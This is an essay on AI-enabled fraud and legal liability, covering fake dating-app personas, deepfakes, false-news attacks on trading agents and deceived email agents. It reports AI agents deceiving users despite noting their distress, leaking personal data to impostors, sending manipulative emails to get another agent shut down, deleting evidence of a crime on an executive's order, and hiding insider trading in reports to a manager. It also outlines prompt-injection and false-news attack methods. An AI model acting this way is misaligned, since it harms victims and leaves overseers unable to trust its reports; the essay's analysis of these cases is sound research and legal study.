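Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that built more than twenty dating apps with help from Claude and advertised them as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles that users saw were invented characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these characters talking to at least 25,000 people. The apps targeted users in the United States and charged them to keep chatting.

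Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. A person sending one message a minute for ten hours a day would have sent 8,400, so the studio would have needed about 280 people to do the same work. Insiders had said that forced labour in the compounds was cheaper than a model. The cost comparison is different for a business that has to pay its workers, and the studio used AI for most of the typing.

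The studio hired some people to do what the AI couldn't, such as live video calls, which persuaded users that the apps were genuine. These workers rarely had to write anything, because another company's model offered them three possible replies and they tapped one.

In this case, AI ran most of the conversations, but the studio made the important decisions. It chose the scheme, told Claude never to admit to being automated, and set the stages of each conversation, leaving Claude to choose the words. Neither had to pick out victims, because users installed the apps and looked for matches themselves. Selling messages under a false promise that a human would answer is ordinary fraud, and the people who intended it are easy to identify here.

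Claude stayed in character in nearly every chat that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including chats in which users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. The models that Gressel and colleagues tested in 2025 had behaved much the same way when asked whether they were AI. Within a single chat, Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, where pretending to be a person does no harm if the user knows about it. Claude could not see how the apps were advertised.

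Anthropic (2025) reported an earlier romance scam bot, a Telegram service that generated dating messages for other scammers to send. In the later case, Claude wrote to dating app users directly. That case shows that fraud with automated conversations now exists on a large scale, though two cases can't establish a trend.

### A video call with a fake executive

A company can lose far more in a single conversation than a dating app's customers do. Fang and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a finance worker at Arup, a British engineering company, paid out $25 million after a video call. The worker thought the company's chief financial officer was on the call, but it was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person's face and voice.

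AI supplied the executive's appearance here, but there is no evidence that it chose the company, planned the fraud or decided how much to ask for. Fang and colleagues wrote at the time that humans still conducted scams of this sort. The criminals also avoided the hardest part of the 2024 phone experiment, navigating a bank's website, because the employee knew how to make the payments and was authorised to make them.

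Companies therefore need a defence against someone impersonating a colleague that doesn't depend on employees spotting the fake. If a second person must confirm any large payment by calling the executive on a number already in the company's records, even a perfect imitation on the original call won't be enough to get the payment approved.

### When AI is only the bait

Some frauds use AI mainly as a sales pitch. On 29 September 2026, the SEC sued two entities behind a supposed trading platform called Cryptoaiml. The SEC alleges that they took about $12.5 million from more than 300 investors between August 2024 and March 2025 (Romero, 2026, *Fake signals, frozen accounts*).

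The sellers worked through WhatsApp groups. One of them posed as the president of the trading firm Citadel Securities, using biographical details from the real executive's page on the firm's website. The sellers told investors that the platform's AI trading signals were right 98% of the time. Investors' accounts showed growing profits, but the SEC says no trading took place. Investors who tried to withdraw money were told that their accounts were "frozen" and that they would have to pay more to unlock them, which is also how many romance-baiting scams end.

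Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports a second lawsuit, filed the same day, against TSAI Pro, which offered to rent out AI trading bots. Its customers lost more than $2.5 million. In the Cryptoaiml groups, supposed fellow investors also posted about their gains to encourage the others.

Neither account of the lawsuits mentions any evidence that a language model wrote those posts or played every member of a group except the victim, though one could easily have done both. Copying an executive's biography and inventing a profit require no AI. As far as the allegations go, people ran the conversations and made the decisions, the advertised AI product did not exist, and no other AI was involved. The SEC named no individuals, and no court has ruled on its claims.

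Scammers can also use AI to attract victims. According to The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million*, the SEC alleged in an earlier lawsuit over WhatsApp investment clubs that the companies had attracted investors with deepfake videos of well-known financial professionals. The Cryptoaiml allegations, as reported, involve only a false claim to have AI. A victim of either scheme might well call it "AI fraud", which makes such cases harder to count.

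### What the FBI's figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where people in the United States report online crime. In 2025, 22,364 complaints referred to AI in some way, with reported losses of $893 million. The table compares AI-related losses with all reported losses for some types of crime.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
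|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Identity theft | 460 | $1.6 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into sending money, often by impersonating an executive or a supplier. The AI-related total for the year is only slightly more than the $25 million lost in the deepfake video call, so another case that size could nearly double it. Romance scams include "distress" calls, in which a criminal may clone the voice of a relative who supposedly needs money urgently. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these calls.

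These figures are a poor measure of how much fraud involves AI. They include only people who reported a crime and mentioned AI, and the losses are whatever the victims reported. Someone who chatted with Claude on one of the dating apps for a month without discovering it was an AI would not appear as an AI case even if they complained. Several volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment suspected their partner was an AI but then persuaded themselves otherwise.

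The count can also be too high. A Cryptoaiml investor would naturally mention AI in a complaint, because the platform claimed to sell it. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, and the figures don't separate scammers who used AI from those who only advertised it.

The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with more than $8 billion in investment losses overall and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers used no AI. The interviews with compound workers are better evidence that victims fail to notice, since all 34 people asked about AI described daily use of ChatGPT.

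The figures also cannot show whether the problem is growing, because 2025 was the first year the FBI reported AI-related complaints separately. Reporting a scam has also become riskier. In another warning, the FBI describes criminals who pose as its complaint staff and target people who have already lost money once. The criminals choose the victims themselves and use AI to generate promotional videos.

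A more reliable count would have to combine the companies' records with the victims' complaints. Anthropic could see that Claude had written to at least 25,000 people on the dating apps, but it published no figure for how much they had paid. The FBI records how much victims say they lost, but it usually cannot tell who wrote to them or whether the writer was an AI.

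## When the one deceived is another machine

The complaints in the FBI's figures come from people, but software can also act on a false message. Trading programs have bought and sold shares in response to news for years, and AI agents now answer email for their owners. A false message sent to one of them can move a share price or cause it to release someone's personal details before any human reads the message.

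### The 2013 Associated Press tweet

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted, "Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The companies in the S&P 500 share index lost an estimated $136 billion in value over the next three minutes. Prices recovered within minutes, once the agency denied the report. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, blame the fall on automated systems that acted on a single unverified headline.

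The hackers needed an account that traders already trusted. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026) tested what someone with an ordinary social media account could do to traders built on language models. Brokers such as Robinhood now let customers connect AI agents to their accounts, so such traders can place real orders.

### What a false post did to an AI trader

The main test used a simple agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. For each decision, the agent received a stock's price and technical indicators, its own position and buying power, and some news. It then chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The researchers added one invented item to the news and counted the attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. Neither changed in 150 repeat runs without an invented item, so chance doesn't explain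 the results. The researchers used historical data and posted nothing publicly.

Across 15 US stocks, false information changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, while messages that tried to give it new instructions did so only 14% of the time. The difference makes sense because the agent's job was to trade on news, and the false information was presented as news. Two false reports, one that a chief executive had been arrested and one that a finance chief had admitted inflating revenue, changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks. In separate tests on specific kinds of event, 87% of the changed decisions moved in the direction the false story suggested, for example from holding to buying after a takeover rumour.

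The agent seemed to respond to signs of credibility. When the researchers removed the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest story, the story's success rate fell from 100% to zero. That comparison used one stock and five runs of each version, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. Giving less weight to an unsourced claim is sensible, but the agent erred by accepting a named source without checking that the source had made the claim.

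Wang and Saxena then tested four models on three stocks, using the twelve stories that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini. In one version they marked the false item as adversarial, as in the main test, and in the other they placed it among the real headlines.

| Model | Decisions changed, item marked | Decisions changed, item unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
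| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed immune only when the false post carried a warning, which a post meant to deceive would not. The item without a warning also came first in the news, so its position may explain part of the change. All four models are older or low-cost, but the researchers argue that small investors would choose cheap, fast models anyway, because the chance to profit from news may last only seconds.

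Adding more AI analysts helped only in some arrangements. On its own, the agent fell for 75% of the attacks in this part of the study. When three analysts debated the news before the agent traded, the rate was 74%, because they tended to persuade each other that the story was true. Agreement among copies of one model that have read the same false post is not independent confirmation. When the analysts worked separately and another model combined their reports, the rate was 9%.

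### From one account to a market

Human traders read different things, react at different speeds and disagree, so somebody is usually willing to buy when others sell. Wang and Saxena argue that AI traders may lack this variety, because thousands of them could read the same feeds, run on the same few models and judge a post's credibility in much the same way. In the October study, a successful attack typically led an agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power. The attacker would pay nothing extra for each additional agent that read the post.

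But the study didn't show that this would move a market. Its financial test was a backtest, in which the agent traded against a record of past prices that its own orders couldn't affect. A single false post barely changed an account's value. Repeated good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average than they would have been without it, mainly because one stock soared, while repeated bad news left them $309 worse off.

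Wang and Saxena's September study did model the effect of the agents' orders. Wang and Saxena first asked three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, what to do with 300 shares when an unsourced headline reported a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation. Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time, usually the whole holding. They then simulated a market in which agents made the same choices as these models, each deciding once every four minutes, while other traders bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value.

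In this market, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. Two hundred agents together held half as many shares, but when they followed DeepSeek's choices, the false headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 92% of runs. A fall that large occurred in 2% of runs with 100 agents and in every run with 300. The agents caused a larger fall with fewer shares because each sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived within four minutes. Each sale also moved prices further as they became more volatile.

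The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on the simulation's design. When each agent made decisions at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs and 600 did in 97%. In a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents. That is roughly 1% of the AI trading accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and have the same model making their decisions. The simulation supports the claim that similar agents can turn a false post into a crash more strongly than it supports any particular threshold.

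US exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price moves too far from its recent average. In 300 simulated runs with 200 or 400 agents, the false headline never triggered this pause, because the recent average fell along with the price. When ordinary software, rather than a language model, froze the agents' own orders after a sharp fall, the mean drop with 400 agents shrank from about 9.6% to 1.1%. Requiring a second source before any trade removed the agents' effect, as long as the second source hadn't copied the first.

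The researchers also replayed the 2013 tweet, changing "Barack Obama" to "the President". DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases and Gemini in 96%, while Luna almost always held the shares, usually replying that the claim needed confirmation. When the tweet named Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies identified the 2013 hack or called the story a hoax. Gemini had apparently recalled the old hoax, which would not help it detect a new one.

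### Agents that obeyed strangers

An AI agent that handles email has to judge who is writing as well as whether the message is true. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. They often tested whether an agent would act for someone other than its owner.

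The agents carried out most requests from strangers that didn't look harmful. One agent gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the text of nine of them. Another agent, which managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, refused a direct request for the owner's Social Security number. But it disclosed the number, along with bank and medical details, when the researcher asked for the emails that contained it.

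A researcher impersonated an agent's owner on Discord by copying the owner's display name, and the agent noticed that the account number was different. But in a new private conversation, the agent accepted the name without checking the number and followed orders to delete its own memory files. Storing the owner's account number in the agent's permanent instructions would reduce this risk on Discord, but Shapira and colleagues point out that other services may not offer an identifier as stable.

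Two agents did better when a researcher posed as their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both recognised the trick and refused to cooperate. But they confirmed their view by asking the owner's Discord account whether it was genuine, and a thief in control of the account would also have said yes. In another case, one agent warned another that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both.

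These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and several people failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The researchers also gave untrusted people direct access to the agents, against the advice for OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran them. A business can't always follow that advice, because an agent that answers customers has to read messages from strangers.

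### One agent misleading another

Most of the deceivers in the study were human, but in one case a researcher used an agent to manipulate another agent. The researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to keep a link to a set of rules that the researcher could edit. Following an instruction added to those rules, Ash sent manipulative emails to another agent to try to make it shut down. Ash also shared the link with a third agent without being asked. Earlier in the study, Ash had refused to forge the sender's address on an email because forgery is the basis of phishing, but that refusal didn't guarantee that it wouldn't mislead another agent in other ways.

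A clearer case of impersonation between agents occurred in Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs' game in which AI agents run competing vending machines. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed as a rival's teammate and got the rival to reveal its strategy. This was one episode in a game, and the information concerned a simulated business, not a person. Still, it shows that the problem includes both the false identity and the other agent's failure to check it before disclosing something valuable.

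### Whether the law protects software from lies

The old English offences of obtaining property or services by deception required somebody to be deceived, which made them hard to apply when the only recipient was a machine. The *Fraud Act 2006* replaced them with an offence that focuses on the false representation and the intention behind it. Under section 2(5), a representation can count as made when someone submits it to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", whether or not a human is involved.

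The explanatory notes in the Home Office's *Fraud Act 2006* (2006) give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, had thought the rule unnecessary, though it accepted that the law was unclear. The government included the rule because a false statement to software is much like a false letter that is posted but never read by a person. An agent that answers email is plainly a system designed to respond to communications, even though Parliament wasn't thinking of language models in 2006.

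The offence still depends on what "the person making it" knows, so section 2(5) covers a person who lies to a machine, but not a machine that sends a false statement without any person knowing about it.

The US wire fraud statute has no equivalent of section 2(5), but prosecutors may not need one. The statute punishes a scheme to defraud, and the Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone relied on the lie or lost anything. The lie must still be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision. A bank that lets software approve transfers has made the software part of its decision, so a lie that gets the software to approve a transfer should count as material.

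Cases about spoofing give this some support. In *United States v. Chanu* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld the wire fraud convictions of two traders who had placed orders they intended to cancel. Programs place many of the orders in modern markets, and the traders' false signals could mislead a program as easily as a person. A harder case would be a message that no sensible person would believe but reliably fools a particular model. A defendant could argue that such a message isn't material because it wouldn't matter to a reasonable person. The prosecution would answer that the defendant chose the message because it would influence the model.

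An instruction such as "Send me the file" is neither true nor false, although it may imply that the sender has a right to the file. If hidden text orders an agent to transfer money, prosecutors may find that a law against unauthorised access to computers fits better than fraud. Ash's planted rules raise this problem, but an invented arrest is an ordinary false statement.

### Investors who never saw the post

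Someone who sold during a crash caused by AI traders may never have read the false post, which makes it hard to prove the reliance that a private securities fraud suit requires. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that investors rely on the market price, because in an efficient market the price reflects public information, including false statements. In *Halliburton* (2014), the Court confirmed that defendants can defeat the presumption by showing that the lie didn't affect the price.

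The presumption of reliance suits a case in which software was the first to act on the lie. The agents' sales make the price reflect the false story, and people who then sell at that price lose money. An agent's owner could use the same argument without having to prove that the agent "believed" anything. The defendant might reply that the presumption shouldn't apply, because a market that crashes when a few hundred programs misread one post is not efficient. Courts usually look at how a stock trades in general, but a crash lasting only minutes would give the defendant's argument some support.

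Investors would also have to prove a loss, and some owners of deceived agents could not. In Wang and Saxena's backtest, repeated good news left most of the accounts better off. Their owners might have nothing to claim, even though they had lost control of their trading. The authorities don't have to show that anyone lost money. The person who wrote the post would face the same questions of falsity and intent as the shareholder who posted about Halden Pharma.

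### An identity number that no human asked for

Suppose Tarn, a US firm that finds missing debtors for a fee, uses an AI agent to trace them. Tarn's agent writes to the AI agent that handles enquiries at Wexcombe Bank, in another state, and claims to be the assistant to the bank's own fraud team. It asks for the record of a customer, Ruth Adler, and the bank's agent sends it, including her Social Security number. No human at either company reads the messages.

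| Element | Easy or contested | Why |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Easy | Tarn's agent doesn't work for the bank, and the log contains its message |
| Interstate communication | Easy | The email crossed a state border |
| Identifying information | Easy | The number belongs to a real person |
| Materiality | Fairly easy | The bank's agent released the record because of the false identity |
| Recipient the law protects | Contested in the US, easy in the UK | The US pretexting statute lists the recipients it covers; the UK Act includes systems |
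| No authority to hold the number | Contested | The bank's own software sent it |
| Money or property | Contested | A Social Security number is probably not property in itself |
| Knowledge and intent | Contested | No person knew of the lie |

The pretexting statute, 15 U.S.C. 6821, covers false statements to a bank's "officer, employee, or agent", or to its customer. Wexcombe calls its software an agent, but Congress in 1999 used the word in its legal sense, meaning someone who has agreed to act for the bank. A court might treat the message as a statement to the bank, because the bank put the software there to receive it. But the statute doesn't list the bank itself, and courts resolve doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

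Tarn could also argue that it had authority to hold the number because Wexcombe's system sent it, but that argument should fail. Permission obtained by fraud is not real permission, so the argument would fail if a human clerk had been tricked into sending the number. The same should apply to the bank's agent, because the bank gave it access to records to help people entitled to them, not to decide who else might have them.

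For wire fraud, prosecutors could argue that the customer record is the bank's property. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court accepted that a newspaper's confidential business information was property. The same reasoning would help a real company in the position of GLM-5's rival, whose strategy was valuable because it was secret. It is less certain to apply to one customer's number, which the bank holds for Adler's protection and does not sell. In the UK, prosecutors could point to the fee Tarn hoped to earn as the intended gain.

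Adler is the clearest victim, although nobody lied to her. Tarn has her number without her consent, and a criminal who got hold of it could borrow in her name. Tarn's agent deceived Wexcombe, which may have to pay to investigate the disclosure and warn its customer. The bank's agent is not a victim in law. US restitution statutes, for example, define a victim as a person whom the crime directly harmed, and software is not a person. If Tarn deletes the number before anyone uses it, Adler may struggle to prove a financial loss.

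Wexcombe may also be at fault. In discussing the Social Security number in their study, Shapira and colleagues ask whether the party that requested the emails is responsible, or whoever created the agent without enough safeguards. Both could be. Adler could complain about Tarn because its agent lied, and about the bank because it let software release her record to a sender whose identity nobody had checked.

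## Who answers for what an agent writes

Nobody at Tarn or Wexcombe Bank had written or read the messages that gave away Ruth Adler's number. Whether the law can hold anyone responsible for an agent's message depends on what the people behind the agent asked for, what they knew and what they could have prevented.

In one earlier case, firm A's agent emails its rival, firm B, "We are going to $60 a unit on Monday. Will you do the same?", and firm B's sales manager agrees. In another, a trading firm's agent posts the false news that Halden Pharma's heart drug has won approval, then sells the firm's Halden shares as the price rises. In each case, the user may have ordered the message, forbidden it or asked only for profit, or an outsider may have hijacked the agent.

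### The user orders the message

If A's manager tells the agent to propose the deal, the manager is as guilty as if he had typed the email himself. The same is true of a trader who orders the Halden post knowing that the drug has no approval.

Criminal law has long dealt with people who act through others. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*, in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know about the poison and passed the apple to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder and the wife was not, because she was an "innocent agent". In US federal law, 18 U.S.C. 2(b) punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they or another person performed it directly. That wording suits software because it doesn't require whatever carries out the act to be a person. The Model Penal Code's version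 refers to an innocent or irresponsible "person", so a state prosecutor might do better to call the AI agent a tool.

Responsibility is harder to assign if the agent exceeds its instructions, for example if the trader asks for an upbeat post and the agent invents the approval. Krook would hold a user responsible for a more serious crime of the same kind if the user foresaw it as possible. English law once applied that rule to accomplices, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned it in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent.

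Nobody can rely on an agent to refuse a criminal order. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes a test from January 2026 in which 16 models monitored staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to protect profits and obey the chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, planned to tell the authorities and had gone to meet the chief executive in the basement. The employee then wrote that he was bleeding and needed help. The chief executive told each model that he had dealt with the employee permanently, and asked it to delete the employee's messages.

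Sixteen models each faced this story ten times. They deleted messages in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those they first discussed the fraud or the violence. Seven models deleted the evidence every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

These models are now old, and one story with a forceful prompt can't show how often an agent would obey in a real office. A model that made no deletions in ten runs could still have a true deletion rate of up to about 30%. But the test does show that an agent can carry out a criminal order without resisting. The executive who gave the order would be responsible for the deletion in any case.

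### The user asks only for profit

Suppose A's manager asks the agent to raise profits and the trader asks for a good return. Kolt asks whether an instruction to make $1 million implicitly limits the methods the agent may use. Most human employees would assume it does.

Neither the trader nor the manager told their agent to commit a crime. The trader could still be liable for securities fraud for recklessly ignoring an obvious danger, but recklessness is not enough to make the manager guilty of criminal price-fixing.

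Deliberate ignorance can take the place of knowledge. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who strongly suspects that the agent is arranging prices with B and turns off its email log to avoid finding out would probably meet that test, but a manager who never thought about it would not.

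*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an early example of an agent with a lawful goal making an unlawful trade. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had GPT-4 manage shares for an invented firm and sent it messages about the firm's poor results. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of the runs. In its reports to its manager, it nearly always left out the tip and attributed the trade to market analysis.

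Apollo researchers repeated the scenario in 2025 with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which also sometimes traded on the tip and hid it. Both models are now old, so neither result is a guide to current trading agents. The experiment is still useful because it separates what the user wanted from what the agent did. The manager asked for better results, without asking the agent to break the law, and received a false report about how the agent had achieved them.

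### Why respondeat superior was built for people

The firm might still be guilty even if the manager isn't. The Supreme Court applied *respondeat superior*, an employer's liability for what its employees do at work, to crime in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), where railway managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. A US company can be guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

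Both conditions seem easy to meet here. A gave its agent an email account and control of prices, and the agent wrote to B to increase A's profit. The trading firm's agent posted about Halden to get a better price for the firm's shares.

But courts developed the rule for human agents, who consent to act for someone else, and software can't consent. An employee's job also limits what counts as their work, whereas an AI agent's job may be defined only by one vague sentence and a list of tools. If a court defined the job by the tools, anything the agent could do with an email account would count as part of its job. In a criminal case, the court would also have to find guilt in the software.

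The threat of prison helps deter an employee from fixing prices, but with software the only deterrent is the liability of the firm and its managers. That is a good reason to extend employers' liability to AI agents, since the firm chose the agent, set its permissions and keeps the profit. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would treat an algorithm as an employee if a company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it.

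In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) object to applying agency law directly to software. They use the law as a list of harms to avoid and look to engineering for solutions. For example, a firm can block an agent's access to a rival's email addresses, whereas it can't easily stop a dishonest employee from telephoning the rival. Their approach could prevent the email to B, but it doesn't settle who should pay if the agent sends it.

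Civil courts can treat an agent's message as the firm's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The claim was for negligence, however, so the passenger did not have to prove that the airline or its chatbot meant to mislead.

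UK criminal law is less favourable to prosecutors. Krook explains that, for crimes requiring a mental state, a company was traditionally guilty only through people senior enough to represent its "controlling mind and will". For economic crimes, a 2023 statute extended this to senior managers, but that doesn't include AI agents.

EU competition law's rule for outside contractors may fit AI agents better. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a firm can be liable for a contractor's part in a concerted practice if the contractor acted under its direction or control. The firm can also be liable if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. A's agent probably acts under A's direction, even if A only told it to raise profits.

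### The user forbids the message

If A's prompt includes "Never discuss prices with competitors" and the agent writes to B about prices anyway, the ban is good evidence that the manager did not intend to fix prices, but it may not protect the firm. In *Hilton Hotels*, a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local convention association. His managers had told him not to, yet the appeals court upheld the company's conviction. If courts treated AI agents like employees, A could be convicted despite the ban.

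A firm can also be liable for its own failure to supervise, which doesn't require a court to attribute the agent's state of mind to anyone. The court would instead consider how effective the firm's precautions were. In the 2023 trading experiment, instructions against illegal trades made them less common but did not eliminate them. A technical block on messages to competitors, or a person who approves each post, does not depend on the model following instructions.

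The trading firm might have told its agent to post only true statements. If the firm let the agent publish without any check, that instruction would be a weak defence against an SEC negligence case or an EU regulator.

### A third party hijacks the agent

Prompt injection means planting instructions in something an agent reads, as a researcher did with Ash's rules. If a Halden shareholder uses it to make the trading firm's agent post the false story, the shareholder has committed securities fraud through someone else's software. Respondeat superior would be a poor basis for holding the firm liable, because the post served an outsider. That could change if the agent also sold the firm's own Halden shares at the higher price.

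Suppose B's manager hijacks A's agent by planting an instruction to send the price email, then accepts the agent's proposal. B's manager wanted a cartel, but nobody at A agreed to one, and A's agent only wrote what B's manager told it to. A court would struggle to find two parties to an agreement, unless someone at A discovered the exchange and chose to keep the new price. The planted text might still count as an invitation to collude under the FTC Act.

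The owner of a hijacked agent may still be to blame. Prompt injection is a well-known weakness, and a foreseeable crime by an outsider doesn't always excuse someone whose carelessness made it possible. Developers face a similar argument when a user jailbreaks a model, or gets past its safeguards. Krook expects developers to argue that the user broke the chain of causation, and would accept that defence only for sophisticated attacks.

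The table assumes that B accepts the proposal and that investors buy Halden shares because of the post.

| Situation | Price-fixing email | False Halden post |
|---|---|---|
| User orders it | The manager and A are guilty | The trader and the firm are guilty |
| User asks only for profit | The manager lacks the required knowledge; A is exposed to civil claims, and its criminal liability is contested | The trader may be liable if reckless; the SEC could sue the firm for negligence |
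| User forbids it | The manager is not guilty; A may still be liable if courts follow *Hilton Hotels* | Liability depends largely on the firm's precautions |
| Outsider hijacks the agent | A has probably not agreed to anything | The hijacker is guilty; the firm may have been negligent |

### Objective standards for agents without intentions

When the user neither ordered nor foresaw the message, the missing element of the offence is usually intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, instead of looking for intent inside the software. The people who design and use the program would have to take reasonable care, even where the law requires knowledge or purpose from a human who acts directly.

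Under that rule, A would be liable if a reasonable firm would have foreseen the email and prevented it. That is easier to show now that Andon Labs has reported the cartels in its vending-machine games.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's mental states partly to protect their freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats had some awareness that the messages were threatening, so that fear of prosecution would not discourage lawful speech. Software has no such freedom, and fear of prosecution can't deter it from writing.

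But Ayres and Balkin themselves insist that humans are the real parties in interest, and humans, unlike software, can go to prison. Under a general rule of reasonableness, a manager who wrote to B personally would be guilty only if they acted knowingly, while one who let a program do it could be liable for carelessness. Carelessness is a sensible basis for damages but a poor one for prison, and the two applications Ayres and Balkin work through, defamation and copyright, are mainly civil. In *Gypsum*, the Supreme Court required intent for criminal antitrust cases partly because it feared that executives would otherwise avoid lawful competition.

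### Attributing the machine's knowledge to the firm

Asil and Wollmann would keep the requirement of knowledge but allow the software's knowledge to meet it. They would hold the firm responsible because it took the risk of using the software. A prosecutor could then convict firm A without showing that anyone there knew about the email.

This avoids lowering the standard for price-fixing, but it makes the case depend on whether the software had the required knowledge. If a court got that wrong, it would convict a firm whose staff had all behaved properly. Even a correct finding would not distinguish a firm that took every available precaution from one that took none, though a judge could consider precautions when setting the fine.

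Gervais and Nay propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Jones Walker explains that they separate attribution from legal status, so a court could treat the conduct as intentional without deciding that the system is a person.

Making the agent a legal person would solve little by itself. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but they acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

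### When an agent splits the job among people

Krook is concerned with agents that hire people. An agent told to make money from Halden shares could pay one freelancer to design a sample press release, another to build a website and a third to share a link. Each would do an ordinary job without knowing the plan. AI agents can already advertise such small jobs on the platform RentAHuman, where one asked for somebody to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona.

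Under innocent agency, whoever directs unwitting helpers to commit an offence is normally responsible for it. Here the director is software, and the person who instructed it may have asked only for profit. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap. He considers five scenarios and four parties in each: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired human. Of the twenty outcomes, he finds the party clearly liable in one, possibly liable in ten, depending on facts such as knowledge, and not liable in nine.

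The count overstates the gap. Five of the twenty outcomes concern the AI agent itself, which current law can't punish in any scenario. Several others come from scenarios in which another party may be guilty, and a scenario has no gap if even one person is guilty. The count also leaves out most civil liability.

Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where a risk is common knowledge, new offences for deliberately bypassing safeguards, and wider liability for developers. Holding users strictly liable has some appeal, because they choose the goal and receive the profit. Strict liability is hard to justify for the freelancer who shared the Halden link for a small fee and was least able to discover the fraud. It could also make the freelancer the easiest target for prosecutors when the user is anonymous.

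### Designing agents to follow the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose to prevent more of these cases by placing legal duties directly on AI agents and, especially in high-stakes settings such as government, requiring developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. An agent would be a "legal actor", with duties but not necessarily any rights. They argue by analogy that if a knife could sense an approaching murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

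*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites California and New York statutes that already refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. Price-fixing isn't among the crimes Kolt lists.

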